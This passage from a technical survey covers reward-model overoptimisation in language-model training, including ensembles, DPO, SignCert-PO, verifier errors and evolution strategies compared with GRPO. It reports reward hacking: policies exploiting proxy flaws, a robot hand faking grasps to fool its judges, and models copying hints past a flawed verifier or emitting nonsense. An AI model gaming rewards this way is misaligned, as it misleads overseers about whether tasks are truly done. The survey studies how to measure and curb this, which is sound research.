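The gold model and the proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture. If they share a weakness, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. The labels never contradicted one another, whereas human judges often disagree. Both differences probably make the proxies look more reliable than they would be as substitutes for people. On the other hand, many of the proxies were far smaller than InstructGPT's reward model, and policies overoptimise soonest against small proxies. The experiments therefore support the existence of a peak in the gold score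 much better than any particular height or position for it.

Human labels can also differ from what the people giving them want. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because its judges preferred clips in which it only appeared to succeed. A gold model fitted to such judgements would reward the same behaviour, so the experiment leaves out this source of error.

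### Several reward models in place of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the experiment with public models and reproduced its main pattern. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers also ran a version with 25 per cent of the labels reversed.

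They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 prompts and combined the scores in three ways:

- **Mean**: the average of the five scores.
- **Worst case**: the lowest of the five.
- **Uncertainty-weighted**: the average minus λ times the variance, usually with λ = 0.5.

Suppose four proxies score an answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. The mean is 2, the worst case is 1 and the uncertainty-weighted score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. If all five proxies score a second answer at 1.5, it gets 1.5 under every rule. The first answer, which one proxy overrated, therefore ranks higher than the second under the mean but lower under the other two rules.

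With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensemble rules improved the final gold score over single proxies by about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean showed some when labels were noisy. The gains in gold score make the improvement sound larger than it is, because on individual prompts with noisy labels the ensembles' answers beat a single proxy's only about 58 per cent of the time.

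PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, removing overoptimisation required a penalty twenty times as large, which considerably lowered the final gold score. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, since a strong penalty keeps the policy near its starting point and so limits how much it can improve.

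Coste and colleagues found that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict how robust it was to optimisation. In one set of five proxies, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are equally robust. That may hold on average across proxies with very different sizes and amounts of training data, but it is little help in choosing among similar ones.

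Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a method that needs less, a single network with three scoring heads. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this network led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models, and both avoided the drop in gold score seen with ordinary PPO.

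An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members disagree. The five proxies that Coste and colleagues used started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the initial values of the scoring head and the order of the data. If long answers usually win in those comparisons, all five will overrate length, and the variance between their scores will stay low. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that policies kept exploiting features that every member of the ensemble overrated.

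### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It treats the policy as its own reward model, with the score

r̂(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

and fits this score to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely than it was under the starting policy π_ref. Here β is the strength of the implied KL penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the curves above.

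In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO never samples new answers during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

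Under weak penalties, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the GPT-4 win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. These results therefore support the claim that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they don't show which formula describes the curve.

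Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one judgement that A beats B and one that B beats A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest for a policy that gives each 0.5, but it is just as low for one that gives each the same tiny probability and the rest to C, which appears in no comparison. In a small artificial task, all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

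Unlike in the gold-model experiments, people made the comparisons and the final judge had no part in producing them, so a shared flaw is less likely to hide the decline. However, GPT-4's verdicts are not a known true score, and with only 256 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Discounting scores that may be wrong

Some work from 2026 keeps a single reward model but gives less weight to the scores it is least likely to get right. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage* that the sign of an answer's advantage matters most in GRPO, because an error that flips the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

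Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a vector of features h by weights w, so the advantage of answer j is w · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change in w that can bring this to zero has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε sets the amount of caution. An answer far from the average features needs a larger advantage to keep a positive weight. If two answers both have an advantage of 0.5 but lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average features, their values of Δⱼ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60 per cent of its advantage and the second gets a weight of −1, so the policy learns to avoid an answer that the reward model scored above average.

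Ono and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions that Coste and colleagues had also used. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score for the smaller policies, and GPT-4.1 Nano did so for the larger ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat a reference answer on the gold score:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
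|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO whose only protection against a faulty score is the usual KL penalty. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO estimates a single reward model's uncertainty using its training data. The ensemble uses the uncertainty-weighted rule with three models.

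SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns. Its lead was large with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and small with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where differences of one or two points are within the variation between runs. On AlpacaFarm, plain Dr.GRPO made both policies worse than before training.

The ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO on all four summary tasks but better on both AlpacaFarm tasks. Coste and colleagues had tested ensembles only on AlpacaFarm data, so their success may not carry over to other tasks. Ono and colleagues put the ensemble at a disadvantage by using smaller models in it to keep the total size equal, but larger models did not fix its poor performance on summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

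On that same task, Dr.GRPO's gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. This peak was below SignCert-PO's final score, so stopping Dr.GRPO at its best point would not have matched SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and the gold score collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by the gold win rate. Someone training on real human preferences has no gold score and would probably get worse results with any of these methods.

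Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, have the reward model predict a range for each score. It learns several quantiles of the reward, and a held-out set of rated answers determines how wide the range must be to contain the true rating 90 per cent of the time. A wide range counts as noise, and each answer's advantage is multiplied by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

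If the real differences within a group have a variance of 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80 per cent of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10 per cent.

They illustrate the need for this with a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded answer scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9, so a good answer that scores 8 gets a negative advantage. Their method would shrink the padded answer's advantage, but it subtracts the same unweighted mean, so the good answer would still be slightly penalised.

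The experiments test only the reward model's predictions. On the half of the test answers it was most confident about, the model explained 54.3 per cent of the variance in ratings on one dataset, against 52.7 per cent for the best alternative. The figures on two other datasets were 79.4 against 77.0 per cent and 98.5 against 95.5 per cent. Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report no policy training and leave wider tests to future work. The ranges are also calibrated on data like the training data, and optimisation moves a policy away from such data. Whether the method improves true returns is therefore unknown.

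### A flawed verifier and a known right answer

In some tasks, the true score can be computed without relying on a model's judgement. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task in which a program can check every answer exactly. Their training signal came from a verifier, a fixed program that accepts or rejects an answer, rather than a preference model fitted to comparisons. The result therefore shows what optimisation does once the training signal has a known flaw, but not how often learned rewards go wrong.

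Each prompt gives the language model six digits, each 1 or 2, and a table that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer is the resulting string of twelve digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

Moya and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers each, with no KL penalty. On test prompts, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The two shares moved in these directions in all five runs, and also in runs that started from a different mixture.

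Copied hints and other errors made up 56 per cent of accepted answers at the start and 98 per cent at the end. If that share had not changed, the rise in acceptance would have lifted correctness to about 44 per cent. The whole decline in correctness therefore came from a shift from correct answers to errors among accepted answers, which the verifier rewarded equally. Moya and colleagues show mathematically that such a shift can reinforce itself, because errors that are already common contribute more to the next update.

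The researchers had taught the model the exploit before reinforcement learning began, so the speed of the collapse is not typical. A model that had never seen a copied hint might have taken much longer to find the exploit, or learned the task first.

They also prove that the problem cannot be detected from even a complete training record. A verifier that accepts only correct answers and one that accepts errors would produce identical records if they accepted the same answers. Only outside information about correctness can distinguish them.

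Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers and use the results to correct each update. The correction lowers the probability of accepted errors, after removing any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter. A run produced 320 answers, so a quarter means at most about 80 audits. However, the audits were always right, and nearly all the errors came from one simple trick.

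## Evolution strategies against policy gradients in language models

Policy gradients, direct alignment and best-of-n sampling can all lower a language model's true score by over-optimising a flawed proxy. Evolution strategies may be less prone to this. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained language models by making random changes to their weights and saw less reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well but is not what the designer wanted. If this holds in general, changing the search method could narrow the performance gap without improving the reward model. But the evidence comes from one task with a written reward, and there is much less evidence about evolution strategies on learned preference scores.

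### Thirty candidates for billions of weights

Earlier evolution strategies for neural networks used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 candidates on models with up to 8 billion weights, and the search could change every weight. Their method is close to the basic evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. After testing the weights θ + σεₙ for each of the 30 noise vectors, it makes the update

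θ ← θ + α · (1/30) · Σ Zₙεₙ

where Zₙ is the candidate's reward as a z-score, normalised in the same way as a GRPO advantage. GRPO compares several answers from one model, whereas the evolution strategy compares 30 slightly different models. Because the method needs no gradients, it takes much less memory than a policy gradient. The computer doesn't even store the noise vectors, since it can regenerate each one from a random seed.

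Qiu and colleagues scored the candidates with greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word). A perturbed model then answers a prompt the same way every time, so any difference in reward between candidates comes from their weights. GRPO cannot train this way because it needs different answers from the same weights, so it samples tokens at random. A 500-token answer then involves 500 random choices, which Qiu and colleagues argue makes GRPO's updates noisier.

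### Results with a reliable reward

In the Countdown task, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with the expression 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A program checks the answer, so the reward is close to the true return.

Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while the best policy gradient method reached 57.5 per cent. They also came first on the other six models, with leads ranging from 0.9 points on the smallest Qwen model to 16.7 points on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every method had the same budget of about 3 million answers.

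These leads depend partly on the software used for the baselines. On the smallest Qwen model, GRPO scored at most 0.5 per cent in one implementation and 13.0 per cent in another. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and the weaker GRPO implementation but ran the stronger one with standard settings, so tuning it might have narrowed the leads.

Evolution strategies did not outperform policy gradients in mathematics. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, three checkpoints trained with evolution strategies scored between 76.6 and 80.6 per cent, and three published models trained with policy gradients scored between 78.0 and 80.6 per cent.

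### A reward for short answers

The test of reward hacking used a reward that left out part of the goal. Qiu and colleagues wanted Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions concisely, and they scored each answer by

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

with length measured in characters. There were only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with "8" as the shortest correct answer, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can and penguins are birds, with "No" as the answer. The reward ignores whether an answer is right, so any single character earns full marks on the sum.

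Both methods generated 30 answers per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, and the researchers repeated every setting with four random seeds. They tried GRPO with eleven KL coefficients β, from 0 to 1. For the evolution strategy, they tried three values of σ, with α set to half of σ and no KL penalty. They then tested each model on eight new prompts, such as one about the capital of France, and sampled 20 answers to each. They rescaled the reward so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means off by 2,000 characters.

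These are the settings that averaged above 0.85, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
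| Evolution, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
| Evolution, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

With β at 0 or 0.01, some GRPO runs produced models that answered in short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues left these runs out of the averages, so the first two rows cover fewer than four runs and make GRPO look better than it was. The evolution strategy never produced such answers, although nothing in its reward discouraged them.

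Evolution also gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. With σ = 0.0015, it earned slightly more reward than the best GRPO setting at about half the KL divergence. Its results also varied less between runs. Qiu and colleagues report a standard deviation 15.5 times as high for GRPO, but this compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable evolution setting. Even the least variable GRPO setting had nearly five times the spread of the more variable evolution setting.

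None of the models was especially concise on average. A reward of 0.919 corresponds to a mean difference of about 160 characters from the shortest answer. Most of the evolved models' answers scored close to 1, so a minority of long answers probably accounts for much of that difference.

This experiment measured behaviour only by reward and KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues used the divergence to indicate how much of the original model's ability remained, and say that it correlates strongly with question-answering performance. Neither measure directly detects a fluent wrong answer. "Milan" would earn the same reward as "Paris" because it has the same number of letters, so the experiment is better evidence about nonsense than about less obvious errors.

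### Why small weight changes might break an exploit

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution resists reward hacking because it maximises the average reward of a population of models, not the reward of one model. They take this idea from Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. With a fixed noise size σ, the quantity that the search increases is

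F_σ(θ) = average over random ε of F(θ + σε)

where F is the reward earned with a given set of weights. If an exploit works only at very precise weights, most of the perturbed models fail to carry it out and the average stays low.

Lehman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial landscapes with two parameters. In one, the reward rose toward a central peak with a small hole of zero reward at the top. With σ = 0.16, the search settled in the middle of the hole, since most of its candidates landed on the high ground around the hole. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge, much as ordinary gradient ascent did. In another, the reward increased along a narrowing path, and a search with large perturbations could not follow it to the end. Averaging can therefore keep the search from reaching a good solution that needs precise weights, as well as an exploit.

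They then trained simulated humanoids to walk, using networks with about 167,000 weights. They took ten policies from each of three methods, all with a reward of about 6,000, and made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each. Policies trained with evolution strategies kept significantly more of their reward than those trained with TRPO or a genetic algorithm. This shows that the averaging affects neural networks. Lehman and colleagues did not test reward hacking, although Qiu and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that evolution strategies are less prone to it.

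How much protection averaging gives depends on how narrow the exploit is. Suppose the reward has a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w, and the weights matter in k independent directions. The average reward at the centre of the peak is then

h · (w / √(w² + σ²))ᵏ

When k = 10, an exploit with height 1 and width σ has an average reward of only 0.03. A genuine solution with height 0.8 and width 5σ averages 0.66, so the search favors it. But if the exploit is also 5σ wide, it averages 0.82 and the search favors it instead.

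The size of each update points the same way. Suppose one of 30 candidates hacks the reward and the other 29 earn the same lower reward. The hacking candidate gets a z-score of √29, or about 5.4. With α = σ/2, it moves the central model by

(σ/2) · (5.4/30) · ε ≈ 0.09σε

This is only 9 per cent of the way to the hacking model. The next iteration draws new noise, nearly at right angles to the old, so the search continues in the same direction only if part of that change already raises the reward. In GRPO, an answer that stands out in this way also gets an advantage of 5.4, but the update directly raises that answer's probability. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that sampling at every token gives GRPO more chances to find a single symbol that exploits the reward.

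*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) raises an apparent objection to Lehman and colleagues. A finite-difference method estimates the slope from R(θ + σε) − R(θ), while a basic evolution strategy uses R(θ + σε) alone. The two estimates differ only by random noise, which disappears as the population grows. But averaging still has an effect, because a finite-difference estimate with a large σ also depends on rewards some distance from θ. Any protection comes from the size of the perturbations and should disappear as σ becomes small.

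### Exploits that would survive

The explanation is plausible for meaningless symbols, but many flaws in learned rewards are probably much broader. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. Small changes to the weights would rarely stop a model from writing at length, so nearly all 30 candidates could get inflated scores. The average score would then rise as the answers grew longer, and evolution strategies would move the weights toward longer answers.

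Image generators provide real examples of broad flaws. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes generators, trained without evolution, that began adding unrequested people and drifting toward an anime style. The learned reward and a separate preference score rose together at first, but the separate score later stalled or fell. A general drift toward anime is unlikely to depend on very precise weights. The copied hints in Moya and colleagues' digit task may be similar, since copying is a simple behaviour that many nearby models could share.

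A population of policies cannot replace an ensemble of reward models, because disagreements among the reward models may reveal an error. When one reward model scores thirty policies, all thirty scores contain the same error, and averaging them does not remove it.

The conciseness experiment is also small. Even if all twelve evolution runs avoided hacking, the true hacking rate could be as high as about 22 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. GRPO also avoided the hack when the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.0167 or higher, and it reached a reward of 0.911 at 0.0167. Evolution's demonstrated advantage is therefore that it needed no KL penalty, which saves the work of tuning one. Someone who already has a suitable penalty may gain little protection from switching to evolution.

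It is also unclear whether the evolution strategy found the exploit and moved away from it, or never found it. Random weight changes combined with greedy decoding may produce meaningless symbols less often than sampling does. In that case, a longer run or a larger population might eventually find them. One test would be to perturb the weights of a GRPO model that had learned the hack, using the same noise as in evolution. If the perturbed models still produced nonsense, the exploit's fragility could not explain the result. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for their wider theory that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward landscape.

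### Larger changes and more varied answers

Later work also casts doubt on whether evolution generally stays close to the original model. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, using either evolution, with 100 iterations per task, or GRPO without a KL penalty. After the first task, Countdown, the KL divergence on that task was 0.21 for evolution and 0.38 for GRPO, in line with the earlier result. But training on mathematics then shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 under evolution and only 0.01 under GRPO. Across three seeds, the ratio of change on other tasks to change on the trained task averaged 0.53 for evolution and 0.23 for GRPO, with wide variation.

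The weights themselves moved about 90 to 100 times as far under evolution. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in a space of billions of weights hardly affect the reward, so noise accumulates in them without anything to correct it. Their formula for the distance is

‖Δθ‖ ≈ α · √(dT/N)

where d is the number of weights, T the number of iterations and N the population size. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 iterations and 30 candidates, this gives 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks, it gives 173.2, against a measured 173.0. Almost all the movement is therefore what random rewards would have produced.

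This drift seems to have hurt general knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution but rose to 78.3 under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, also found large weight changes but less forgetting. When they reset the smaller changes to zero, often more than three-quarters of all changes, performance on the trained task stayed about the same. They attribute the forgetting reported by other researchers to overfitting on small training sets. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, so overfitting could explain part of the disagreement.

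Ba and colleagues also measured how often a model finds a correct answer in several attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate with a single answer, and Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. They gave the two methods roughly equal amounts of computation and averaged the results over several benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1: original | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: evolution | Pass@32: original | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: evolution |
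|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO scored higher with one attempt (Pass@1) on every model, and evolution scored higher with 32 (Pass@32). In the first three rows, where the models trained on school mathematics problems, GRPO lowered Pass@32 below its original level. Ba and colleagues suggest that GRPO concentrates probability on fewer ways of solving a problem, while evolution keeps more of them available. But some differences are small, and evolution slightly lowered Pass@1 on Qwen2.5-7B.

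The Pass@1 results also suggest that evolution's clear lead with single answers on Countdown does not extend to every task or way of matching the budgets. The advantage at Pass@32 is useful only if something can identify the correct answer among the 32. A program can do this in mathematics, but a flawed reward model might select a wrong answer that it scores too highly.

### How many candidates are enough

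Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer candidates. After 300 updates on the same school mathematics problems, these were the average training rewards:

| Model | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

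Going from 16 to 64 candidates raised the reward by 0.035 on the smallest model and by only 0.003 on the largest. Ba and colleagues suggest that larger models have more helpful changes close to their current weights. But the largest model was already near 0.9 after 100 updates and had little room to improve, so the small effect of adding candidates is weak evidence about harder tasks.

Evolution strategies may sometimes need only two candidates. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han trained capable models on binary rewards for right or wrong answers. With a population of two, training improved the models when they didn't convert the rewards to z-scores, and got worse or collapsed when they did. Two different numbers always have z-scores of 1 and −1, so a chance difference of one correct answer produces as large an update as a difference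 of fifty.

The same problem could arise when a reward model gives two candidates almost equal scores, because normalising the scores would exaggerate a difference that may be pure error. A larger population reduces the effect of such random errors on each update, but it does not correct a consistent bias towards one kind of answer.

### Evolution on learned preferences

These experiments used answer checkers or written rules. Evolution Strategy Optimization, or ESO, sounds like the missing test on learned preferences, but the method is close to an ordinary policy gradient. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *When Evolution Strategy Meets Language Models Tuning*, start from the evolution update and replace its random noise with the gradient of a sampled answer's log-probability:

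εⱼ = ∇ log π(aⱼ | x)

They also replace the reward of the perturbed model with the reward of the answer itself, so the method never runs a perturbed model. The resulting loss is

L = Σ (r̄ − rⱼ) · log π(aⱼ | x)

where rⱼ is the reward of answer j and r̄ is the group's average. Minimising it makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, as GRPO does without the division by the standard deviation. ESO does not average over nearby weights, so the argument about fragile exploits does not apply to it.

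Huang and colleagues tested ESO on Anthropic-HH, a set of human comparisons of dialogue answers, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 rated ESO's answers above the human-preferred ones in 40.7 per cent of 1,000 cases, compared with 40.2 per cent for PPO, a difference well within sampling error. DPO did better than both. They attribute this partly to the reward model, which matched only 63 per cent of the human choices, where guessing would match 50 per cent.

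*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real test because it runs CMA-ES on learned rewards. It first fine-tunes a model on examples, training only small matrices added to the attention layers. It then breaks each matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each. The directions stay fixed while CMA-ES searches over the strengths, of which there are only about 1,800 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

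ESSA did well for such a small search on rewards that a program can check. It scored 86.7 per cent on school mathematics, against 82.3 per cent for GRPO training the same added matrices and 87.0 per cent for GRPO training the whole model. On instruction following it scored 55.5 per cent, against 48.3 per cent for GRPO training the added matrices and 69.2 per cent for GRPO training the whole model.

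Another comparison kept the trainable parameters the same and changed only the search method. On MATH500, ESSA reached 72.3 per cent with its smallest matrices, while GRPO reached at most 51.0 per cent, even with larger ones. The choice of search method can therefore make a large difference when the reward is reliable.

Korotyshova and colleagues also trained models on two learned preference rewards, one for general helpfulness and one for the Anthropic-HH data. They report that ESSA matched or exceeded the smaller version of GRPO in these comparisons. For helpfulness, the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the final score, so exploiting an error in that model would have raised ESSA's score. The result shows that CMA-ES can maximise a learned reward, but not whether people would prefer the answers.

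Because CMA-ES uses only rankings, a reward model's errors affect it only when they change the order of candidates. The small search space may also offer some protection by limiting how far the language model can change, but it may prevent improvements that the full version of GRPO can reach.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the reward model by testing whether random weight changes make the preferred answers in a dataset more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

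No published experiment seems to have compared a preference model with the true return by training a language model on each with the same evolution strategy. The closest is the PASTEL experiment, which compared learned preference weights with true ones, but it evolved small decision trees for simulated users.

Gao and colleagues' gold-model design could be used for the missing experiment. Researchers could train one language model with evolution and another with PPO on the same proxy, then repeat both runs on the gold score to measure the performance gap for each method. They would also need to compare gold scores at equal proxy scores, because a method can appear to resist reward hacking only because it optimises the proxy less.

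## Policy search from preferences without a reward model

A policy search that uses the judges' preferences directly has no reward model to exploit. PB-EDPS already worked this way, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues left open whether the whole search converges. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, proved convergence for a related method, ZPG. Like an evolution strategy, a zeroth-order method uses only a function's values and not its gradient, and ZPG gets those values indirectly, from comparisons.

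### From votes to return differences

ZPG repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and perturb the policy's parameters from θ to θ + μv.
2. Run the old and the perturbed policy N times each, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
3. Show each pair to M judges and record the share p who prefer the trajectory from the perturbed policy.
4. Turn each share into a return difference with the inverse of the link function, σ⁻¹(p), and average the N differences.
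5. Update θ ← θ + α · (d/μ) · (average difference) · v, where d is the number of parameters.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a 73 per cent share means a difference of 1. A unanimous vote would mean an infinite difference, so ZPG trims the shares. The experiments kept them between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the difference at 6.9. The factor d makes up for the small part of the gradient that a random direction captures.

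ZPG converts the share of votes on each pair into an estimated difference in return before averaging. The average therefore estimates the difference in mean return, which avoids the conflict between win rates and mean returns that affected PB-EDPS. The conversion needs many judges per pair, because a share based on one answer can only be 0 or 1.

Bringing the squared size of the gradient down to ε takes at most on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, where d is the number of parameters and H is the episode length. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this bound by 256. This is a worst-case bound, and real problems may need far fewer answers.

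Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5 × 5 grid in which about half the cells carry a random reward, positive or negative. The agent takes 20 steps, and each move goes the opposite way 40 per cent of the time. The policy had only 100 parameters, one for each action in each cell. A program simulated 1,000 judges, who each compared 1,000 pairs per update, giving a billion answers over 1,000 updates.

ZPG reached an average return of 1.94, against 1.80 for PPO on a fitted reward model. Online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons and resetting its reference policy, reached 1.71, and ordinary DPO reached −4.13. Zhang and Ying partly attribute PPO's lower return to an inaccurate reward model. That seems doubtful, because the model was a simple table fitted to half a billion answers. PPO had a KL penalty that ZPG lacked, which may explain a gap this small.

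### Assuming the wrong link function

ZPG requires a known link function, as does fitting a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The link is logistic if each judge adds Gumbel-distributed random noise to a value that all judges share. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different curve, the probit. Researchers still disagree about which model describes people best. Kallus (2025) warns in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy, and develops a way to train policies without assuming a particular link function.

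*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example of how this can happen even with unlimited data. Judges prefer outcome A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 80 per cent, and A to C 90.3 per cent. The logistic link fits these figures exactly with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link that rises in a straight line and then flattens fits them just as well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

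Now let the policy choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second. B is worth 0 under both, so the best choice depends on the link, which the comparisons cannot reveal. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, but B would then be the better choice under both links.)

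The stakes in this example are tiny, and a wrong link may often do little harm. In a second grid test, Zhang and Ying used judges with a Weibull link, which makes the order of presentation matter. A trajectory better by one point wins 71 per cent of the time in one position and 75 per cent in the other. The methods that wrongly assumed a logistic link lost at most about 0.1 in return.

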